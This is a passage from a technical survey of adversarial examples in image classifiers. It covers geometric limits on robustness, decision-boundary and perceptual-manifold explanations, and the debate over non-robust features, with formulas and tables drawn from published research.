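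To get numbers for real tasks, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with $d = 100$ on each of two datasets and estimated its smoothness. For CIFAR-10, they calculated that a change of 10% of a typical image's length is enough to fool any classifier on at least a quarter of the images. In their tests, changes of about 0.02% fooled two ordinary networks on their most vulnerable quarter of images, and 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained one. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the limit was 36%, but 1.4% was enough to fool the most robust network tested. They thought that their smoothness estimate was too cautious and the true limits were lower, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 50 to account for the result on the robust CIFAR-10 network.

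They also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share adversarial changes. This could explain why attacks transfer, regardless of how either network learned. However, the theorem guarantees a shared change only at about the size of the general limit, and the attacks that transfer in practice are much smaller.

The assumption of a smooth generator is open to doubt. The theorem covers every classifier, including human vision, so if people resist small changes to an image, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with a very large $d$. Fawzi and colleagues drew this conclusion and noted that $d = 100$ is small enough to be compatible with human robustness.

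### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

The distribution of natural images is unknown, but an experimenter can choose the distribution of noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to apply a concentration result to real networks. Suppose that someone adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of an image, and that a linear classifier then errs 1% of the time. If the weight vector has length 1, the noise moves the score by a Gaussian amount that also has standard deviation $\sigma$. A Gaussian variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary must be $2.33\sigma$ from the original image. For an error rate $\mu$, the distance is

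$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian variable. The noise itself has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is about $55\sigma$ in 3,072 dimensions. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a noisy image is typically 5.54 from the original, while the nearest error is only 0.23 away. A low error rate under large random changes thus implies an error about 24 times closer.

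For nonlinear classifiers, the limit of $2.33\sigma$ applies to noisy images and not to the original. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if any classifier errs on 1% of noisy images, at least half of the noisy images lie within $2.33\sigma$ of an error. Linear classifiers reach this limit exactly. The original can be much farther from any error. For example, a classifier that errs only on inputs more than about $57\sigma$ from the original would still fail on 1% of the noisy images, and most noisy images would be close to the edge of the region where it errs.

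Ford and colleagues then measured both distances for trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the linear formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. For noisy images, the distance to the nearest error in five networks was close to the largest possible given their error rates, and adversarial training helped mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

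The agreement was weaker for some individual images. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack aimed at any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

These measurements suggest that a network that makes very few errors in large noise would also be hard to attack. They do not explain why noise causes errors. People can still recognise noisy images that networks misclassify, so the noise distribution does not make these errors unavoidable.

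### Estimating the limit from real images

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated how much vulnerability concentration forces on real datasets. They looked for the arrangement of errors that would be hardest for an attacker to exploit. More exactly, they searched for a region of input space that contains at least a chosen share of the images, such as 5%, and has as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. For L-infinity budgets the search has these steps:

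1. Sort the training images by the distance to their fiftieth-nearest neighbour, so that images in dense areas come first.
2. Take a chosen fraction of the densest images and group them into clusters.
3. Enclose each cluster in the smallest box centred on it, and extend the box by $\epsilon$ on every side.
4. Treat everything outside the extended boxes as the error region. An attacker can push an image into it only if the image lies outside the original boxes.
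5. Adjust the fraction in step 2 until the error region has the required size with the fewest vulnerable images, and choose the number of boxes that does best on test images.

Any region found this way shows that errors could be arranged to leave at most that share of images vulnerable. A better search might find a region that leaves fewer images vulnerable, so apart from sampling error, the result is an upper bound on the vulnerability that concentration forces. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of images and boxes grow together. For L2 budgets, they built the regions from balls instead of boxes.

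On CIFAR-10, they found a region that contains 5.94% of test images, and 18.13% of test images lie within 8/255 of it. For regions of similar size, the share of images within the budget was 8.13% at 2/255, 13.66% at 4/255 and 28.83% at 16/255. On MNIST, with regions containing about 1% of images, the share rose from 3.64% at a budget of 0.1 to 9.92% at 0.4. They also matched the size of the region to the error rates of actual networks, including the adversarially trained ones of Mądry and colleagues and an MNIST network by Schott and colleagues. The last row of the table compares their 5.94% region with the network by Bartoldson and colleagues that leads RobustBench.

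| Dataset and budget | Region: errors without and with attack | Network: errors without and with attack | Network by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 1.35%, 8.28% | 1.20%, 10.70% | Mądry and colleagues |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.08%, 2.12% | 1.00%, 20.00% | Schott and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 14.22%, 29.21% | 12.70%, 52.96% | Mądry and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 5.94%, 18.13% | 6.32%, 26.29% | Bartoldson and colleagues |

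On CIFAR-10, attacks added about 40 percentage points of error to the network of Mądry and colleagues and 15 to the matched region, so concentration made at most about three-eighths of the added errors unavoidable. Attacks add 20 points to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and 12 to the region of similar size. Much of the earlier gap therefore came from the training methods of the time. On MNIST with an L-infinity budget, the network of Mądry and colleagues was already close to the estimated limit in 2017.

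With L2 budgets, concentration seems to force very little adversarial error. Expanding a CIFAR-10 region with 5.14% of the images to include everything within a distance of 0.49 raised its share to only 5.83%. Gilmer and colleagues had already found a similar result on MNIST. They cut off 1% of the digits with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this region was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate.

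Later work changed which regions the search may consider. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) returned to regions with a flat boundary. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) required a minimum level of label uncertainty in the region. The original search ignores labels, so it may place the errors on images that no sensible classifier would get wrong. Excluding such regions can only raise the estimate of forced vulnerability, which narrows the gap between the limit and real networks.

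### Images that an attacker can make identical

A classifier with no errors on unaltered images escapes the concentration argument but can still face a limit. Suppose that a three and a seven are less than $2\epsilon$ apart. An attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and the classifier must then get one of them wrong. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an exact limit. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, pairing two images costs nothing if the attacker can make them identical, and 1 otherwise. If $C$ is the lowest average cost of pairing the two classes, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach under attack is

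$$\frac{1 - C}{2}$$

To calculate it, they took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and measured the distance from every image in one class to every image in the other. They marked the pairs no more than $2\epsilon$ apart and used a standard matching algorithm to find as many marked pairs as possible without using any image twice. If there were 400 such pairs, for example, $C$ would be 0.8, and every classifier would misclassify at least 400 of the 4,000 images (10%) under attack.

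The calculated limit was zero for almost every L-infinity budget. The exception was 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey. With L2 budgets, the limit rose above zero, but adversarially trained networks did worse than the limit required, and the difference grew with the budget. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training stopped converging above a budget of 1.5, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. Yet an attacker needed a much larger budget on the two CIFAR-10 classes than on the other datasets to force every classifier down to guessing.

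This result conflicts with a suggestion by Shafahi and colleagues. They found that CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack than networks trained on MNIST digits enlarged to nearly the same number of dimensions, with or without adversarial training. They attributed the difference partly to a lower fundamental limit for CIFAR-10, since photographs are more varied than digits. But the measured limit was higher for the pair of CIFAR-10 classes. That measurement used only 4,000 images, however, and a larger sample would contain more close pairs from different classes. Mahloujifar and colleagues pointed out that Bhagoji and colleagues did not establish how the limit for a sample relates to the limit for the full distribution. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) later used optimal transport to derive further limits for the distributions themselves.

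Bhagoji and colleagues calculated this limit exactly for two Gaussian classes, and it can be severe. Suppose that each of 3,072 pixel values averages 0.03 standard deviations above zero in one class and 0.03 below in the other. A linear classifier can combine these small differences to reach about 95% accuracy. An attacker who can change each value by 0.03 standard deviations can cancel all of them, leaving every classifier no better than guessing. Geometry can therefore make every classifier completely vulnerable, but only if the classes are this close in every pixel.

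Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that real image datasets do not have this problem, because images with different labels are well separated. If the separation is more than $2\epsilon$, a classifier could assign each input to the nearest class. An image moved by at most $\epsilon$ would still be within $\epsilon$ of its own class and more than $\epsilon$ from every other. They proved that accuracy and robustness should both be achievable with locally Lipschitz functions, whose output changes at no more than a fixed rate near each input. They attributed actual networks' failure to achieve both to training methods that either do not enforce this smoothness or do not generalise well enough to new images.

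### What could fill the gap

Real networks are more vulnerable than these geometric limits require. The size of the gap is not enough to identify its cause, because weights that match the images poorly, reliance on brittle patterns, too little training data or interference between features could each produce a gap of the same size.

The gap also does not show that training could close it. Mahloujifar and colleagues found regions where errors would do little harm, but they did not find classifiers whose errors fall in those regions, and they warned that learning such a classifier might be very difficult or impossible. The nearest-class rule likewise requires knowing where each class lies, and a training set provides only examples from each class.

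*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist even when no algorithm can reliably learn one. It describes a family of tasks in which one input value always indicates the correct label on unaltered inputs, but a small change to that value can make it indicate the wrong one. The other values also determine the label and resist small changes, but the rule linking them to the label differs from task to task. Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs. Yet every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% across the family. The geometry of these tasks does not force any vulnerability, and nearly all of the gap between achievable and learned robust accuracy comes from information missing from the training examples.

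## Decision boundaries and the region where natural data lie

If geometry does not make most of the observed vulnerability unavoidable, the cause may be where networks place their decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. A correctly classified image has an adversarial example whenever a boundary lies within the perturbation budget of the image. Several explanations start from the fact that natural images fill only a tiny part of the input space, so training gives a network little information about the rest.

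### The data manifold

An image made of randomly chosen pixel values looks like static. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and a natural change such as a turn of the head alters many pixel values together. Researchers therefore often assume that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculated in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images, and that 153 of the 784 directions do so for MNIST.

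The manifold is an idealisation. A true manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but according to *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, the number of dimensions in which images vary differs widely within a class, even between nearby images. Whether an image counts as "on" or "off" the manifold therefore depends on how the experimenter approximated the manifold.

Ordinary training adjusts a network according to its outputs on the training images, which lie on or near the manifold of natural images. Two networks can agree on every natural image and disagree almost everywhere else. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) models each class as a low-dimensional manifold and lets the attacker move to any point close to it. The set of such points has as many dimensions as the input space, so a classifier can be correct everywhere on the manifold and still misclassify points very close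 to it.

There are three main accounts of how decision boundaries lie near the data manifold. Tanay and Griffin proposed that a boundary can cross the manifold in the right place but tilt so far that it lies close to the data. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that the boundary follows the whole manifold, with shallow dents that put each image on the correct side. Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks assign each class vast regions away from the manifold, so every image is close to regions assigned to all the wrong classes.

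### Tilting without losing accuracy

Suppose that inputs have two coordinates and that the second is zero for every natural input. Cats have a first coordinate of 1 or more, and dogs have one of −1 or less. A linear classifier computes the score

$$s = x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta$$

and outputs "cat" if it is positive. When $\theta$ is zero, the boundary is a vertical line halfway between the classes. Increasing $\theta$ tilts it towards the horizontal axis, where the data lie. The score of a natural input is always $x_1\cos\theta$, which keeps its sign for any angle below 90°, so the classifier stays perfectly accurate. But the size of the score is also the distance to the boundary, and this shrinks.

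| Tilt $\theta$ | Accuracy on natural inputs | Distance from the cat at (1, 0) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 1.000 |
| 60° | 100% | 0.500 |
| 80° | 100% | 0.174 |
| 89° | 100% | 0.017 |

At 89°, the boundary point nearest to this cat is about (0.9997, −0.017). The attacker hardly changes the coordinate that distinguishes cats from dogs and instead moves the input off the manifold.

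Real images vary at least slightly in every direction, so tilting the boundary has some effect on accuracy. Tanay and Griffin calculated this effect for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of inputs, but makes typical distances to the boundary about six times smaller. They measured the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between a classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. This angle can approach 90° with almost no effect on accuracy if the data have a direction of low enough variance.

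Tanay and Griffin offered an explanation for why training would produce such a boundary. Some tilting is useful because the best classifier for a task often differs from the nearest-centroid classifier. Tilting beyond that point makes a classifier easier to attack without making it more accurate on new images. In their experiments with linear classifiers, this excess tilting was a form of overfitting. When the penalty on large weights was too weak, the classifier used directions of low variance to fit its training images more closely. A suitable penalty prevented the strongest adversarial examples.

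*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the decision boundary's tilt relative to the data manifold. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so if the boundary crosses the manifold at a right angle, the gradient points along the manifold and attacks change visible features of the image. This would explain why attacks on adversarially trained networks often resemble the wrong class, but other accounts also predict this resemblance.

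### Weights that training leaves unchanged

Melamed and colleagues found that a decision boundary can lie close to the data without any overfitting. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and trained only the weights from the input to the hidden layer. All the data lie in a linear subspace of the input space. Each training update to a neuron's weights is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the same subspace, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. This part does not affect the output for natural inputs, which have no component in the perpendicular directions, but an attacker can use it to change the output by moving an input in those directions.

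Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions, $\ell$ the number perpendicular to the data, and $k$ the number of the $m$ hidden neurons that are active at a given input. With standard initial weights, the part of the network's gradient perpendicular to the data has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. If CIFAR-10 images lay exactly in a subspace of 216 dimensions and half of the neurons were active, this length would be at least 0.48. The fewer dimensions the data have, the steeper the function is away from them.

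A steep gradient at one point does not guarantee that an attack will work, because the gradient may change as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues also proved that moving along a single line perpendicular to the data can flip the prediction for any natural input. The distance needed is proportional to the size of the network's output and also depends on how many neurons are active. However, the proof requires $\ell$ to be at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden neurons for images of CIFAR-10 size in a 216-dimensional subspace. They described this condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

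Even in this setting, the boundary need not be close to the data. Reducing the standard deviation of the initial weights from $1/\sqrt{d}$ to $1/(d\sqrt{2})$ limits the perpendicular gradient to $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. An L2 penalty on the weights has a similar effect because it shrinks the leftover weights by a constant factor at every training step, but this can be slow. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.0005, reaching the same limit takes about 87,000 steps.

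Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. As they shrank the first layer's initial weights, attacks perpendicular to the data and unrestricted attacks both needed larger changes to the input, while attacks within the subspace needed about the same change. Because the experiment changed the suspected cause directly, it is good evidence that initial weights left unchanged by training cause vulnerability in small networks when the data lie in a linear subspace. Photographs are a harder case because CIFAR-10 images vary a little in nearly every direction, so training can alter all the weights. Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds as an open problem. In deeper networks, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noted, small initial weights in every layer would also shrink the signal as it passes through the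 network.

### A boundary that follows the data

Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. At first the boundary between two classes has a random position. Training pushes it towards any training images that are on the wrong side, and mostly leaves it alone where the images are already on the correct side. The boundary therefore moves mainly towards the manifold and soon lies close to it. In a slower second phase, training bends the boundary into dents that put each group of images on the correct side.

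The dents can be shallow because the network's confidence changes steeply in the directions perpendicular to the manifold. This steepness makes training easier, since the boundary need not bend sharply between neighbouring images from different classes, but it also lets a small perpendicular step change the prediction. According to this account, adversarial training deepens the dents, and accuracy falls because the boundary must then turn more sharply. Close to two neighbouring images with different labels, one side of a dent looks like a tilted boundary, so the two accounts overlap locally. But Tanay and Griffin's boundary can be flat and cross the manifold once, while Shamir and colleagues' boundary runs alongside the manifold everywhere.

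Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in small simulations with two or three input dimensions. They could not see the boundary of a CIFAR-10 network directly, so they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary during training. The distance fell quickly during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further. But they acknowledged that it was already small before training, as the theorems about random networks predict, so clinging accounts for only part of the boundary's closeness to the images.

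They also approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They used it to split PGD changes into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples they showed, the perpendicular part alone was almost enough to fool the network. The part along the manifold hardly affected the output, although it made recognisable changes, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make it look like a 2.

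The finding that attacks are nearly perpendicular to the data manifold is weaker evidence for the dented boundary than it may seem, because almost every direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. If the manifold has 30 dimensions in a space of 3,072, a random direction has on average only about 1% of its squared length along the manifold. Attacks would therefore be nearly perpendicular even if the boundary had no particular relationship to the data. The finding is still evidence against the idea that typical attacks move an image towards real images of another class.

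The model also has difficulty explaining transfer, which Shamir and colleagues named as its main open problem. They hoped that the common shape of the manifold would help explain it. But a shared manifold gives two networks only the same set of perpendicular directions, which number in the thousands. For an attack to transfer, both networks must also give the wrong answer in the same one of those directions. Another objection comes from the experiments in which Melamed and colleagues moved the boundary away from the data by starting training with small weights. The inward pressure is evidently not strong enough to keep every trained boundary equally close to the data.

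### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold. Gilmer and colleagues had already found errors with an attack that stayed on their two spheres. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, extended this to images. They knew the manifold exactly because they wrote the procedure that generated the images, which randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts.

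After a standard attack, the closest image on the manifold to the attacked image was nearly always the original, so the attacks had left the manifold almost perpendicularly. The same pattern appeared on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where the manifold around each image was approximated from its fifty nearest neighbours.

For on-manifold attacks, Stutz and colleagues changed the inputs to the image generator instead of the pixels. On the letter dataset, the attacker could adjust a letter's position, slant, size and rotation within set limits, so every result was still a valid image of that letter. These attacks also fooled the networks, but they were much harder to find than pixel attacks and usually changed the pixels more. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, the generators were trained on each class. These generators are imperfect, so some of the images they produced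 may not lie exactly on the true manifold.

They also varied the number of training images between 250 and 40,000. Resistance to on-manifold attacks improved along with accuracy on new images, so they classed on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors. Resistance to the usual attacks did not depend on this improvement. This difference suggests that the two kinds of error have at least partly different causes.

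Tilting the boundary cannot produce on-manifold adversarial examples. In the two-coordinate example, a cat at (1, 0) must still move a distance of 1 along the axis to become a "dog", whatever the tilt. An on-manifold error requires the boundary to cross the manifold in the wrong place. The dented-boundary model can accommodate such errors if the dents have the wrong shape between training images, but the cause would then be too little data rather than the boundary's closeness. Salvatore and colleagues regard on-manifold examples as proof that leaving the manifold cannot be the full explanation. Their account allows for attacks in any direction, because a large class region can lie close to an image on any side, so it does not predict that on-manifold attacks will be harder to find.

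### The size of the regions assigned to each class

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that class a probability above a chosen threshold. Despite its name, it need not be a thin surface. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that most increases the class's log probability. They keep pixel values between 0 and 1 and stop when the probability passes the threshold. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting set of images in two ways.

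The participation ratio measures how evenly the images vary in different directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This estimate equals $d$ when the images vary equally in $d$ directions and not at all in the others. The other estimate compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In a set with $d$ dimensions, the ratio $\mu$ of the larger distance to the smaller has the cumulative distribution $1-\mu^{-d}$. The two distances become closer as the dimension grows, so the median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.03 in 24. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension, so for networks this method gives only a lower bound.

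The perceptual manifold of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Natural images of a single class had a participation ratio of about 10 and a nearest-neighbour dimension of about 24. On ImageNet, an ordinary network had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images of one class. Samples from the ordinary networks' perceptual manifolds looked like noise. The researchers also found images that CLIP confidently matched to a meaningless string of letters.

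Salvatore and colleagues used a simple model to explain why a high dimension would make networks vulnerable. They treated a perceptual manifold as a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and a randomly placed centre, inside a cube with $D$ dimensions. If $R$ is the root-mean-square length of its semi-axes, the average squared distance from a random point in the cube is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}\right)^2$$

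The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, and the second from the directions in which it is too short to reach the point. If the ellipsoid is large enough for the second term to be zero, the distance is about 22.6 for $d = 20$ but only 1.4 for $d = 3{,}060$, below the 1.74 that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows.

The model predicts that more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, farther from random points. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. Both dimension estimates fell as robust accuracy rose. The average squared distance from random noise rose from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. This exceeds 512, the formula's maximum for any ellipsoid, but gradient ascent finds only an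 upper bound on the shortest distance. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and correlated strongly with those from noise. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

Even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, far above that of natural images. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the three classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, had samples that were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. Salvatore and colleagues concluded that excessive dimension is the fundamental origin of adversarial examples and that robustness requires reducing it.

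### Whether high dimension is a cause

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold of a continuous classifier has the full 3,072 dimensions, because if the network's probability for a class is above the threshold at some image, it stays above it after any sufficiently small change. The same is true of a perfectly robust classifier and of human vision, since a person still sees a cat when a photograph has faint noise in every pixel. Comparing networks' perceptual manifolds with natural images exaggerates the difference between networks and people, because the set of images that people would call cats is also much larger than the set of cat photographs.

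The participation ratio distinguishes between networks, but it depends on where the sampling starts. A million images of uniform noise, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. For an ordinary network, gradient ascent changes the noise so little that the samples keep nearly all of its variation, so their ratio should be near 3,060. In an informal rerun that started from images that were each a single colour, the participation ratio fell to about 3 and the nearest-neighbour estimate to about 13. Single-colour images vary in only three dimensions, so here too the ratio reflected the starting images.

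The starting point may also explain part of the correlation with robustness. Uniform noise has a total variance of 256 across all pixel values. For the most robust networks, ascent covers a squared distance of 600, so the changes made by the network's gradient outweigh the original noise, and the participation ratio can fall sharply. The ratio then partly measures, indirectly, how far ascent had to go. Robustness means roughly that the region of another class is far away, so the correlation would partly restate robustness.

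A region can also have high dimension and still be far from other images. In the ellipsoid formula, a ball of radius 1 in all 3,072 dimensions is about 21.6 from a typical random point, almost as far as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. Conversely, a region can be close to every point while filling little of the space, for example if it consists of many thin threads. For an attacker, the important quantity is the region's distance from natural images, which neither dimension estimate measures directly.

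A high participation ratio is not sufficient for vulnerability. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, the linear classifier has no adversarial examples, but its perceptual manifold for the white class would have a high participation ratio. Sampling that manifold would involve starting from noise and brightening the pixels in the right half of the image. Even if this added 0.25 to each of those pixels, with values capped at 1, the participation ratio would still be about 9,800 out of 10,000.

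The class regions of ordinary networks also appear high-dimensional under another method, which starts from images instead of noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from training images of other classes and let the optimiser move only within a randomly oriented flat subspace. Two flat subspaces typically meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. A class region's dimension can therefore be estimated from the smallest subspace in which the optimiser reliably reaches that class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, subspaces with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, which implies that the class regions have more than 3,000 dimensions.

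This estimate and the participation ratio measure different things. For curved regions, the estimate depends on how much of the view from the starting image the region fills, so a large region can have a high estimated dimension even if it is far away. The estimate also relies on gradients, so it understates the size of a region that the optimiser fails to find. Still, the result supports the claim that ordinary networks assign very large regions to every class.

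In the same experiments, Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions were more resistant to random noise and to fifteen common kinds of image corruption, so high dimension does not always go with fragility. Wider networks and those trained on more images also had higher-dimensional regions, while training on random labels reduced the dimension. Averaging several networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. These tests did not include adversarial attacks, so they do not directly conflict with the correlation across the 18 RobustBench networks. But Ford and colleagues had linked errors in noise to nearby adversarial examples, which suggests that the two kinds of robustness are related. Whether robustness rises or falls with dimension seems to depend on which networks researchers compare and how they measure dimension.

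None of the 18 networks had been trained to have low-dimensional perceptual manifolds. Adversarial training pushes the regions of other classes away from the training images, which could both lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy. To separate the effect of dimension from the effects of factors that change with it, an experiment would have to reduce dimension directly, without adversarial training, and test whether robust accuracy rises under strong attacks.

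## Predictive but brittle patterns versus flaws of one model

Most accounts based on decision boundaries attribute adversarial vulnerability to a network's behavior away from natural images, where the training data give it little guidance. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that networks learn this vulnerability from the data. Images contain faint patterns that help predict the label. A network trained for accuracy learns to use them, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change. A person does not use these patterns and so sees no difference. Alternatively, adversarial examples may exploit model-specific bugs, irregularities of one trained network that match no predictive pattern in the data.

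### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a data feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is also $\gamma$-robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

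$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$, so an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative.

For a linear feature $f(x) = a \cdot x / s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of $a \cdot x$, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that the correlation under attack is

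$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{s}$$

Here $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $a$ for an L-infinity budget and the ordinary length of $a$ for an L2 budget.

Suppose that cats have the label +1 and dogs −1, and that the L-infinity budget is 0.05. One input value describes ear shape and is either +1 or −1, matching the label 90% of the time. Another 100 values describe texture. Each averages 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single texture value predicts the label only weakly, but averaging all 100 cancels most of the noise.

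| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 0.80 | 0.75 | 90% | 90% |
| Average texture | 0.95 | −0.63 | 99.9% | 2.3% |

Training that rewards only accuracy favours the texture.

Under this definition, a mixture of a robust feature and a useless one can count as a non-robust feature, a flaw that Goh also pointed out. Suppose one more input value is pure noise with standard deviation 0.01, and a network computes the ear shape plus 50 times this value. The result has a usefulness of 0.72, and an attacker can lower it to −1.52 by changing only the noise value. Yet only the ear shape is predictive, and it is robust. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary has the same structure, since its accuracy comes from one direction and its fragility from another in which the data hardly vary. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples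 are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. The definition therefore cannot show whether the vulnerability comes from the data or the network, so the case for brittle patterns depends on experiments.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model in which the most accurate classifier uses brittle patterns. The two classes are Gaussian, with opposite means and the same covariance. When the directions are uncorrelated, the most accurate classifier weights each one by the difference between the class means divided by the variance, so it can rely heavily on directions in which the data vary little. Suppose the class means are ±1 in one direction, with standard deviation 1, and ±0.1 in another, with standard deviation 0.05. The best classifier weights the second direction 40 times as heavily as the first. Compared with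 using the first direction alone, this raises accuracy from 84.1% to 98.7% but reduces the distance from a class mean to the boundary from 1 to 0.125. Tanay and Griffin attributed excess tilting of the boundary to overfitting, whereas in this model the boundary tilts because that improves accuracy. Adversarial training here makes the classifier weight the directions as if each had extra variance, so it relies less on the brittle ones.

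### Rebuilding the training images

To test whether real datasets contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images and kept the test images as they were. They built a "robust dataset" from CIFAR-10 in these steps:

1. Train a network adversarially.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the pixels of the starting image until its activations in the network's last hidden layer are as close as possible to those of $x$.
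4. Label the result $y$.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

The starting image is unrelated to the label $y$, so the only patterns that predict $y$ should be those the robust network uses. The control was a "non-robust dataset" built by the same method from an ordinary network. Its images still looked mostly like the starting images, so they seemed mislabelled to a person.

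Two further datasets were meant to isolate the patterns that attacks change:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Pick a target class $t$ for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list, so that every cat becomes a "deer".
3. Use PGD to change the image by at most 0.5 in L2 distance so that the network outputs $t$.
4. Label the altered image $t$.
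5. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

With random targets, an image's visible content should give the new network no information about its label. Fixed targets make that content misleading, so a network that learned from the fixed-target set what cats look like would classify them as deer and score close to zero on the ordinary test.

| Training set | Intended source of information about the label | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack (L2, 0.25) |
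|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | All patterns | 95.25% | 4.49% |
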